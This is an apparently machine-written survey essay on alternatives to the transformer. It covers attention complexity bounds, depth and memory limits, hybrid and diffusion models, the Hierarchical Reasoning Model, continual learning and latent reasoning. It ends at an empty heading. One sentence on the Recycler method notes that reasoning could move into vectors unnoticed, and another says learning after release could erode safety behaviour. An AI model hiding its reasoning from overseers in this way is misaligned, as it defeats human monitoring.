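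Softmax attention returns a weighted average, but multiplying the queries by a large number puts almost all the weight on the best key. For a million keys, the method multiplies the queries by 160, so a key that scores one point below the best gets e⁻¹⁶⁰ times the best key's weight. The dot product of the attention output with the original query is then within 0.09 of the highest score, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives that score exactly. A much faster algorithm for attention would therefore refute the hypothesis.

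The best-known version of the result, which Josh Alman and Zhao Song published in 2023, assumes that each vector has a number of entries proportional to log n, that the entries can be as large as a constant times √log n, and that the error must shrink like a power of 1/n. When the entries are smaller, Alman and Song's algorithm takes nearly linear time. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) stresses that the lower bound rules out fast algorithms only when they must be extremely accurate. If the error had to be below 1/n, a text of a million tokens would need an error below one millionth, but language models often run on numbers that are accurate to two or three digits.

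Faster exact methods are also possible in theory when the vectors have a fixed length d. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gave one, and Huang and Chen improved it. Their algorithm takes nearly linear time for d = 2 or 3, about n^(4/3) for d = 4 or 5, and n^(3/2) for d = 6 or 7. But the attention heads of Kimi K3 use keys with 128 entries, for which the exponent is about 1.97. At a million tokens, that would save roughly a third of the steps, though the formula omits overheads that would probably cancel the saving.

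### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Textbook statements of the quadratic limit usually rest on a different assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes every clause in a formula true. A clause looks like "x or not-y or z". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for clauses of three variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c > 0. Under the strong version, for any fixed fraction, however small, no algorithm can reduce the exponent n by that fraction once clauses are allowed to be long enough. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so refuting the ordinary one would refute both.

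Genewein and colleagues say AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the ordinary hypothesis. The word "candidate" is now too cautious. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an internal OpenAI model found a proof on 16 October 2026, and OpenAI checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Anthropic independently found an algorithm.

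Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For any fixed clause length, it counts all the solutions in about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so both hypotheses are false. Two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

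The statement "exact attention needs quadratic time if the strong hypothesis holds" is therefore still true but useless, because its condition is false. The limit itself survives because it depends on the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, and the strong hypothesis was only a reason to believe that one.

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist now at MIT, found the link between them in 2005. His proof splits a formula's n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes that clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, meaning the vectors are orthogonal. Each half gives a list of N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so an algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in N²⁻ᵟ steps would solve the formula in about 2^((1 −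 δ/2)n) steps, which would contradict the strong hypothesis.

This argument shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability, but not the reverse. The new algorithms are for satisfiability, so the argument does not turn them into fast algorithms for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin confirms in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) that the conjecture about orthogonal vectors is still open and that nobody knows how to refute it with the new methods. Huang and Chen add that the proofs of the attention bounds rely on the hardness of orthogonal vectors, so the refutation does not invalidate them. The result should now be stated as conditional on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, exact attention needs roughly quadratic time.

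Chukhin proves a version of that hypothesis, without unproven assumptions, for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. This is evidence for the hypothesis, but such circuits are weak. They need enormous size just to compute whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, so we can infer little about ordinary programs from a limit on them.

Some support from satisfiability also remains. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point to a hypothesis that allows clauses of any length and is unaffected by the new algorithms. Williams' argument works for such clauses too, so this hypothesis still supports a quadratic bound for long vectors, though not for vectors with only c log n entries. Brunner and colleagues mainly recommend another replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2 to the power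 L^(1 − ε) for formulas of length L. It preserves many results about very hard problems with a tiny loss in the exponent, but it doesn't support the quadratic bound, because the 2^((1 − δ/2)n) algorithm in Williams' argument would be too slow to contradict it.

The main reason for doubt is that results reported that month contradict two long-held assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. Theorists had assumed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding all the shortest routes in a network of n points takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Anthropic and refutes a related hypothesis about sums of more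 numbers. Decades without a faster algorithm are therefore weaker evidence that none exists than they were a year ago.

Still, a refutation of this kind needn't matter in practice. For a million items, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n². If a similarly small improvement refuted the hypothesis about orthogonal vectors, the theorem about attention would lose its support, but processing a long prompt would take about as much computation as before.

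### What one pass through the network can compute

Depth also limits transformers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and gates that can take a majority vote. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of that length, which is generous by practical standards.

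A transformer does many computations in parallel but few in sequence, because its number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. That is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE and someone reads out a list of swaps. After swapping positions 1 and 2 the order is BACDE, and after swapping 2 and 5 it is BECDA. Complexity theorists expect that no TC⁰ circuit can follow an arbitrarily long list like this. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass, whatever its weights.

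Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that written reasoning relaxes the limit. A model that writes down the cups' order after every swap needs only one easy update at each step. The benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

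These theorems describe what some choice of weights could do, but they don't show that training would find those weights. They also apply to inputs of unlimited length, so a network with 61 layers can follow a fairly long list of swaps in one pass before the limit matters.

Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal found in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar recurrent designs have the same limit as the transformer, even though they update their state at every token. The simple updates that make these designs quick to train also allow a shallow circuit to imitate them.

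A small change to linear attention can avoid this. In the delta rule, each token multiplies the running summary by (I − βkkᵀ), and K3 keeps β between 0 and 1. Riccardo Grazzi, Julien Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, let it go up to 2. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix becomes

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 |
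| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

which swaps two columns of the summary, as someone would swap two cups. So the limit on depth does leave room for a core that does something a transformer can't do in one pass. Whether that is worth having is less clear, because a transformer that writes out its steps can do it too.

### How much a fixed-size summary can hold

The limit on memory needs no unproved hypothesis, only counting. A summary of b bits can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᴸ possible texts of length L. If there are more texts than states, two different texts must leave the network in the same state, and a model asked to repeat the text will give the same answer for both. It will be wrong at least once. Perfect copying therefore requires

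b ≥ L × log₂ V

Samy Jelassi, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this argument in *Repeat After Me* (2024). They also showed that a transformer with just two layers can copy very long strings. It searches the original for the last few tokens it wrote and outputs the token that followed them. In their experiments, transformers did far better than state-space models at copying text and at finding a number in a phone book.

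But the counting limit is loose. K3's 69 linear layers together hold about 108 million numbers, or 1.7 billion bits at two bytes each. A token carries about 17 bits at most, so the proof rules out perfect copying only beyond roughly 100 million tokens, a hundred times K3's longest input. In practice, errors start much earlier because stored items interfere with each other and fade. The theorem correctly predicts which design will be worse at exact recall, but only experiments can show how long the input must be before the difference appears.

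### From a limit to a better design

None of these proofs shows that a better design exists. The quadratic bound applies to every program that computes exact attention. A rival can avoid the bound by computing a different function, but it may then lose an ability. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2025), by Alman and Hantao Yu, considers tasks such as finding the two most similar documents in a large collection. A transformer can do this, but if the hypothesis about orthogonal vectors holds, no model of any design can do it reliably in much less than quadratic time.

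The other limits don't favor the challengers either. The depth limit applies to state-space models as well as transformers, and the memory limit applies only to designs with a fixed-size summary. Together they make a decent case for hybrids but give little reason to expect attention to disappear. Experiments are needed to find out how often real work runs into any of these limits.

### Tests in which only the design differs

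*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google, is the classic warning about new architectures. The team started from a standard transformer with 223 million weights and rebuilt dozens of published improvements to it in the same software. They trained each version on the same web text and tested it on tasks such as question answering, summarisation and translation. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had come from the same codebase the team used.

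One explanation is that many of the original gains came from details of the software or from luck. Another is that Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed at values chosen for the ordinary transformer, so a design that needs a different learning rate would look worse than it is. That objection has some force, but an inventor who tunes only the new design also biases the comparison, in the new design's favor.

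*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights and found that the best design at one size wasn't always the best at another.

NVIDIA ran one of the most expensive matched comparisons published. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe, Wonmin Byeon and colleagues trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse where they had to copy from the input or learn from examples in it. On a phone-book test, their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number. Mamba's summary of the input seemed to hold an approximate version of the number, roughly as one would expect from a fixed-size memory that is too full.

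Waleffe and colleagues also found that adding a few attention layers fixed most of the weakness. They trained a hybrid in which 4 of 56 layers used attention, 24 used Mamba-2 and 28 were feed-forward layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times faster on long inputs.

Moonshot's report *Kimi Linear* (2025) tested the hybrid design that later went into K3. It compared three models, each with 48 billion weights (3 billion active per token) and trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.2 for the model with full attention in every layer. On RULER, which tests recall from long inputs, those two models scored 84.3 and 81.3. The third model, a hybrid with the simpler Gated DeltaNet,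 scored lower than the first hybrid on both tests.

The same report varied the share of attention layers in smaller models. Error on unseen text was lowest when one layer in four used full attention and the rest were linear. It was higher when only one layer in sixteen used full attention, and slightly higher when every layer did. So the linear layers here improved learning a little as well as saving computation.

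Moonshot estimated that full attention needs about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same quality. If that figure carried over to K3, which is uncertain, linear attention would account for only about a sixth, on a logarithmic scale, of the 2.5-fold gain from K3's whole recipe.

Mamba-3, which Aakash Lahoti, Kevin Li and colleagues published in 2026, changes the state-space layer. Its update uses the previous input as well as the current one. It also processes several of the layer's inputs and outputs together, so the chip does more arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory. MiniMax had complained about the low ratio of arithmetic to memory access when it abandoned linear attention.

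The third change lets the state rotate. A network can track whether a string has an odd or even number of ones by storing +1 or −1 and flipping the sign at every 1. Mamba-2 can't flip the sign because it can only shrink its state by multiplying it by a positive number. Rotating the state by half a turn multiplies it by −1, and Mamba-3 learned the task that Mamba-2 had failed.

At 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the full version of Mamba-3 scored on average 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet, the next best design, and about 2 points higher than a transformer. The transformer was still better at retrieving facts from the input, and the report predicts that linear layers will mostly be used alongside attention.

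All these tests were well below frontier scale. Training compute is roughly six operations per active weight per token, so DeepSeek V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Test | Largest size | Training tokens | Compute relative to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues (2021) | 223 million (standard model) | About 34 billion | Less than 1/50,000 |
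| Waleffe and colleagues (2024) | 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | About 1/20 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 48 billion, 3 billion active | 1.4 trillion | About 1/130 |
| Mamba-3 (2026) | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | About 1/3,700 |

DeepSeek V3 is already two years old. A matched comparison at the frontier would mean paying to train a flagship model twice, which a company has little reason to do. In the tests, hybrids consistently performed at least as well as transformers at moderate scale. No test showed a pure replacement outperforming transformers at any scale when exact recall mattered, and none covered the long reinforcement learning that now shapes the best models.

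### Text diffusion

Diffusion models for text usually keep the transformer's layers but don't have to write tokens one at a time from left to right.

In the most common version, the training program picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a text with probability t. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The penalty is

(1/t) × the sum of −log p over the hidden tokens

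where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The factor 1/t makes up for the fact that fewer hidden tokens produce a smaller sum, so a text with a quarter of its tokens hidden has its penalty multiplied by four.

To write an answer, the program starts with a row of hidden tokens. The network predicts all of them at once, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest probability. The network then predicts the rest again, using the kept tokens as context. An answer of 256 tokens might take 32 passes, whereas an ordinary model would need 256.

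Choosing several tokens in one round can cause errors, because the program chooses each one independently. Suppose the next two words could be "Buenos Aires" or "Mexico City" with equal probability. If the program samples both words in the same round, half the time it will get "Buenos City" or "Mexico Aires". Using more rounds reduces such errors but also reduces the saving. The program also can't simply reuse stored keys and values as an ordinary model does. The text on either side of a position may have changed since the last round, so each round has to process many positions again. Newer systems solve part of this problem by writing in blocks from left to right and using diffusion only within a block.

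The change is large by the size test used so far, because the model no longer works by picking one token and appending it. But the network is still a stack of attention and feed-forward layers, so its status in Rush and Frankle's wager is unclear.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), by Shen Nie, Fengqi Zhu and colleagues, was the first serious test of the idea at scale. They trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They also trained ordinary models on the same data, and the two kinds performed comparably on six tasks when trained with up to about 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of DeepSeek V3's compute. This showed that a capable language model doesn't have to write from left to right, but it didn't give anyone a reason to switch to diffusion.

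Later that year, Mihir Prabhudesai, Mengning Wu and colleagues reported a possible reason in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. They trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same limited text. Repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four passes with ordinary models and about a hundred with diffusion models, probably because each pass hides different tokens for the diffusion model to predict. Ordinary models still did better when fresh text was plentiful and compute was limited. The finding would matter most if developers ran out of good text before they ran out of chips, but the experiments used far less text than any frontier model does.

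The largest of these projects, Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 (2025), reached 100 billion weights. It averaged 73.2 across a wide set of benchmarks, against 73.6 for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, and generated text about twice as fast as comparable models. This isn't a matched comparison. Ant Group converted an ordinary transformer already trained to write from left to right, and much of LLaDA2.0's knowledge comes from that earlier training. The result therefore mostly shows that conversion works and that the benefit is speed.

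### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Few claims about a new architecture have been checked as thoroughly as those for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the network behind the failed LessWrong forecast. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the model in June 2025. It has 27 million weights, less than a fiftieth of GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task.

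The network has two recurrent parts, which the company compared to brain processes that run at different speeds. The fast part works out details over several steps, then the slow part updates the overall plan and starts the fast part again. An outer loop around both parts feeds the result back in so that the network can improve its answer several times before it stops.

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, the model's published score was 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. The model also solved 55% of the very hard sudoku puzzles and 74.5% of the large mazes it was tested on. The language models in the comparison solved none of either. Many readers concluded that the model's brain-like hierarchy gave it something transformers lacked.

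ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model in August 2025 on a set of unpublished puzzles. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which is lower than the published figure but still remarkable for such a small network, and only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation then took the system apart to see which pieces mattered:

- It replaced the two-part network with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Without any special tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points.
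- It varied the number of times the outer loop ran. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and further rounds raised it more.
- It trained the model only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would later have to solve. The score on public puzzles fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the ability came from practice on those very puzzles, with little transferred from others.
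- It reduced the number of altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating grids or exchanging colours. About 300 copies worked nearly as well as the original 1,000.

The third result also affects the comparison with language models. The network identifies each puzzle by a learned label, so it can't attempt a new one until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. This is allowed, and the answers stayed hidden. But o3-mini and Claude first received each puzzle in their prompt, so the two sets of scores measure rather different things.

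The result mostly held up, but the explanation for it was mostly wrong. Most of the performance came from repeated refinement and training on the test puzzles, while the architecture that gave the model its name added little. A later model supports this reading. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced the original model's two parts with a single network of 7 million weights, kept the refinement, and reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

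No outsider could have learned this from the headline score. Outsiders had to use hidden puzzles to check the score, then run a transformer in the same harness to test what produced it. They could run the transformer comparison only because Sapient had published its code.

### Subquadratic's claim

Claims about a model are much harder to check when a company sells access to it without releasing it. Subquadratic, a start-up, claimed in 2026 to have a language model whose attention avoids quadratic growth in computation at very long inputs. The theorem about attention doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to exact attention or extremely close approximations. A large saving would also have a precedent. At the end of a million-token text, a layer of K3.1 Pro that attends to 2,048 earlier tokens makes nearly 500 times fewer full comparisons than ordinary attention would, although choosing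 those tokens takes extra work.

Anyone who can use such a model can measure its accuracy, speed and price at different lengths. These measurements can show that a product is useful, but not why. Investors may be subsidizing a low price, and a quick response may come from using many chips. Outsiders would need the code, the weights, or at least a count of operations on known hardware to establish how the computation grows. They would also need a model with ordinary attention and the same training to establish that the architecture is responsible for the accuracy.

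The choice of accuracy test matters too. Many tests of long inputs hide one odd sentence in a long text and require the model to find it, which suits any method that can pick out a few relevant tokens. In a harder test, the model would have to find the two matching records in a list of thousands, without any hint about what they have in common. This is close to the orthogonal vectors problem, so theory predicts that a model using truly subquadratic compute should eventually fail.

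## Prototypes that learn after release or reason without words

Most of the rival architectures reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but a frontier model built on any of them would still stop learning at release and do its long reasoning in writing. Critics of the present design cite these two limits most often, and researchers now have prototypes that relax each of them.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

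A company can't simply leave training on after release, because a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights, a and b, can show it. The model multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1.

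Now the model trains on one new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so b has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while a rises to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. The model could have fit both facts with a = 3 and b = −1. Training did not find that solution because the old example was no longer in the data.

Replay, or mixing old examples back in, would have found it. Replay also helps large models, but it needs the original training data, which people adapting someone else's model often don't have. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) looks at what happens without it and traces much of the forgetting to the weights that produce the scores of words missing from the new text.

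When a model trained on English is trained further on Korean, each step raises the score of the token that came next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. The English word "barked" never comes next, so every step lowers its score. Adam, the usual optimiser, makes this worse because it divides each weight's average gradient (the calculated direction and size of the adjustment) by that gradient's typical recent size. A steady gradient of 0.00001 therefore moves a weight as far as a steady gradient of 0.1.

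A small change to the optimiser that counters this effect removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, and didn't impair the new learning. Combined with replay, it removed about 80% in a test on Korean. These are large reductions for roughly one line of code, but in a model that learned every day, the remaining loss would occur again and again. Using a larger model may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for learning from feedback after release, cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

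### Notes and retrieval

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights unchanged. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning after release. At the first, a model learns from earlier turns of a conversation but loses what it learned when the conversation ends. At the second, it writes to an external store and consults it in later sessions. The weights change only at the third level. The first two are already widely used, in chatbot memory and in agents that keep files of instructions for themselves, while the third is still a research topic.

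Retrieval is a common form of the second level. A program turns each stored note into a vector, turns the user's question into another, and copies the notes with the most similar vectors into the model's input. This adds new facts immediately and can't damage old ones. It fails if the search returns the wrong note or if nobody wrote down the relevant fact.

Keeping everything in the input avoids the search, but the input fills up quickly. Several companies advertise inputs of one or two million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that a small model averaged about 152,000 tokens of output per task. At that rate, two million tokens would hold a full record of 13 tasks, so an agent that works for months has to summarise or search its own history.

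Notes also suit some kinds of change better than others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes domains that are new to a model from facts that change while the task stays the same. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. The paper concludes that some kinds of change require new weights, while others need only external tools.

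### Weights that change during use

Test-time training is the most direct way to make a model learn while it works. Before or during an answer, the program takes the material in front of the model, computes an error on it, and adjusts some weights to reduce that error. The linear attention layers in Kimi K3 already do something very similar. If S is the running summary, k a key and v its value, the error in recalling v is

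½‖Sk − v‖²

and its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of size β against that gradient gives

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

which is exactly the delta rule. So K3's summary can be seen as a tiny network that trains on the text as it arrives. But the program starts a fresh summary for each new text, so nothing the model picked up is carried over.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, replaces such a grid with a small neural network. This memory module changes its own weights when an input differs from its prediction, while the main model stays frozen. Nested learning, which its inventors at Google call a new paradigm, extends the idea to a series of layers, ranging from those that adjust immediately to those that seldom change. The fast layers can then store a new fact without disturbing older knowledge in the slow ones.

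Google's test model for nested learning, Hope, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and beat ordinary transformers on several benchmarks. According to the publication Transformer, those tests measured how well Hope retained information, but not whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks Google is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". When asked, lead author Ali Behrouz doubted that the method was enough for continual learning.

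Other researchers try to write new facts into ordinary models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family twenty facts, one after another, and tested the earlier ones after each update. Sometimes a model stopped using a fact even though its weights still raised the probability of the right answer. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve stored knowledge, which could be easier to fix. But twenty facts is far fewer than an assistant would have to learn if it took in hundreds of corrections a day.

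Even a working method for learning after release would create a problem for the company selling the model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is the loss of certification, and that chip time matters less. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way to train a model without altering the released file. Those references would remain formally valid, but the model would behave differently after learning, so someone would still have to test it again.

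Users can also teach a model the wrong things. A model that updated after every chat could learn to be abusive from enough bad feedback, or lose its original training through well-meant corrections. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that even harmless use could gradually weaken a model's safety behaviour. These risks give companies a reason to keep weights frozen even if researchers solve forgetting.

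### Frequent retraining

All the leading companies already use a slower alternative: training the model further in private and releasing a new version. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.4 in November. GLM-5.3, released between the last two, used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, according to *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, a Hugging Face download page for the model.

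Smaller updates can take very few computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. It writes the correction as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. If the two smaller matrices are each 16 wide on their short side, they have about 131,000 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The method works well for modest adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

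Retraining keeps a person in charge of what the model learns, and the company can mix in old data and test the result before release. But a correction a user makes on Monday won't help on Tuesday, and may never enter the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions as continual learning because the system doesn't adapt to its own experience until a developer decides it should.

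### Whether notes already count as learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues count conversation and external storage as continual learning, but Liu asks for much more. In his view, a system that learns as people do would gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb new knowledge without overwriting the old. Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the AI company Pathway, told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that her company began working on new architectures because retrieval, long inputs and memory weren't enough.

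The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. He may be right, but his claim is about AI's effects and doesn't settle whether a file of notes counts as learning.

The disagreement is mostly about skills. A note can record that a customer has moved to Lisbon, and a model that reads it will behave as if it had learned the fact. Writing a note that makes someone better at chess is much harder. Coding agents fall in between, because a written procedure for a particular codebase can replace a lot of practice. If notes turn out to be enough for most paid work, customers will have little reason to care whether the model's weights changed.

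Notes and retrieval, though, change the form of AI systems only slightly. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month left in the year, his prediction will probably come true only if notes or retraining count as a solution.

### Feeding vectors back instead of words

In written reasoning, the program converts the network's final vector into a single token, and the next step starts from that token. Coconut, a latent reasoning method that Shibo Hao and colleagues published in 2024, instead feeds the vector straight back as the next input, repeats this several times, and returns to text for the answer.

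A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each is 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the roughly 17 bits a token can carry. The useful ratio is smaller, because much of a vector is redundant or noisy. An ordinary transformer also passes vectors forward, since later tokens use the keys and values of earlier ones, but that information only moves up through the layers. A conclusion that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer of the next step only through the written token.

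A vector can also represent several unfinished ideas at once, such as many possible routes through a maze, whereas someone describing a route in words has to pick one branch and may have to backtrack. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof of this advantage for deciding whether a network contains a path between two points. The number of latent steps grows in proportion to the network's size, while written reasoning can need a number of steps that grows with the square of that size.

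Training is the difficult part. A network can train on all the tokens of a written solution at once, because the correct earlier tokens are already there. In Coconut, each latent step needs the output of the one before it, so ten steps take ten passes in sequence. There is also no human record of the correct 4,096 numbers for each latent step, as there is of written solutions to mathematics problems. To work around this, Coconut starts training with written steps and gradually replaces them with latent ones. Its only direct training signal is whether the final answer is right.

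These problems seem to get worse with size. Fan and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each method answered correctly.

| Method | 124 million weights | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no reasoning steps | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Earlier latent method (CODI with SIM-CoT) | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
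| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

LOTUS places 150 blank positions after the question and runs the whole network over them six times, adding each round's output to the next round's input. All 150 positions are updated together, so the number of sequential passes stays at six. The model is also trained to predict the matching token of a written solution from the vector at each position. The reasoning phase ran 2.5 times faster than written reasoning when the written steps were short formulas, and 6.9 times faster when they were full sentences.

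This is the best evidence so far that the gap isn't inevitable, but it depends on having written solutions to copy. The strongest reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning, often with no example to imitate, and they reason at far greater length. One small model wrote 152,000 tokens per task, about a thousand times the 150 positions in LOTUS.

*Recycler* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gives the model both the chosen token and the previous token's final vector at each step, through a small adapter. ByteDance reports that models using this method outperformed others with two to three times as many weights, and that it still helped when introduced late in training. A company could therefore adopt it without giving up written reasoning, though some of the reasoning might then move into the vectors unnoticed.

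### Pathway's BDH-CQ

The most publicised prototype of 2026 combines latent reasoning with learning from examples. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model with 150 million weights that Pathway built for the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It reads a puzzle's examples one at a time and updates a memory S after each. Then it works on the test grid in a separate workspace H, which it revises over and over before it produces an answer:

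Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, example t)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

U and F are learned functions whose details Pathway keeps secret. The weights never change during a puzzle, whereas the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had to train on each puzzle's examples first.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. At the lowest latent effort setting, it solved 21%. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, so each cost about $0.0007. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% and cost about eleven times as much per puzzle, after a large price cut.

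Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy sposób „myślenia” AI. Model rozwiązuje problemy bez używania języka* notes that the two costs were calculated differently. Pathway counted only chip time, while Luna's price also has to cover OpenAI's other expenses and any profit. Elsewhere in their paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run with the same score, which would reduce the advantage to about threefold. Luna is also a general language model, while BDH-CQ only solves grid puzzles.

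When the examples showed two to four bars sorted by height, the model sorted five bars almost perfectly, but it got only 8 of 24 cases right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model seems to learn a procedure that works when the number of bars is close to that in the examples and breaks down when it is further away.

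A month later, a much plainer system did better on the same public puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, half as many as BDH-CQ, that was trained on ARC data and solved about 76% of the puzzles. A faster configuration solved about 44% in roughly 17 minutes on one chip, which costs about $0.002 per puzzle at $3 an hour. Engdahl and colleagues kept the evaluation puzzles' examples out of training, so if Cognizant didn't, its model had an easier task. Even so, BDH-CQ's score is weak evidence for latent reasoning, because a small transformer designed for grids can score well above it.

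Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced BDH-CQ's score without access to the weights, though they are also co-authors of the paper. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion weights follow the same scaling laws as transformers, but they don't publish the data, which would matter far more than the result on puzzles.

### Looped models reach the market

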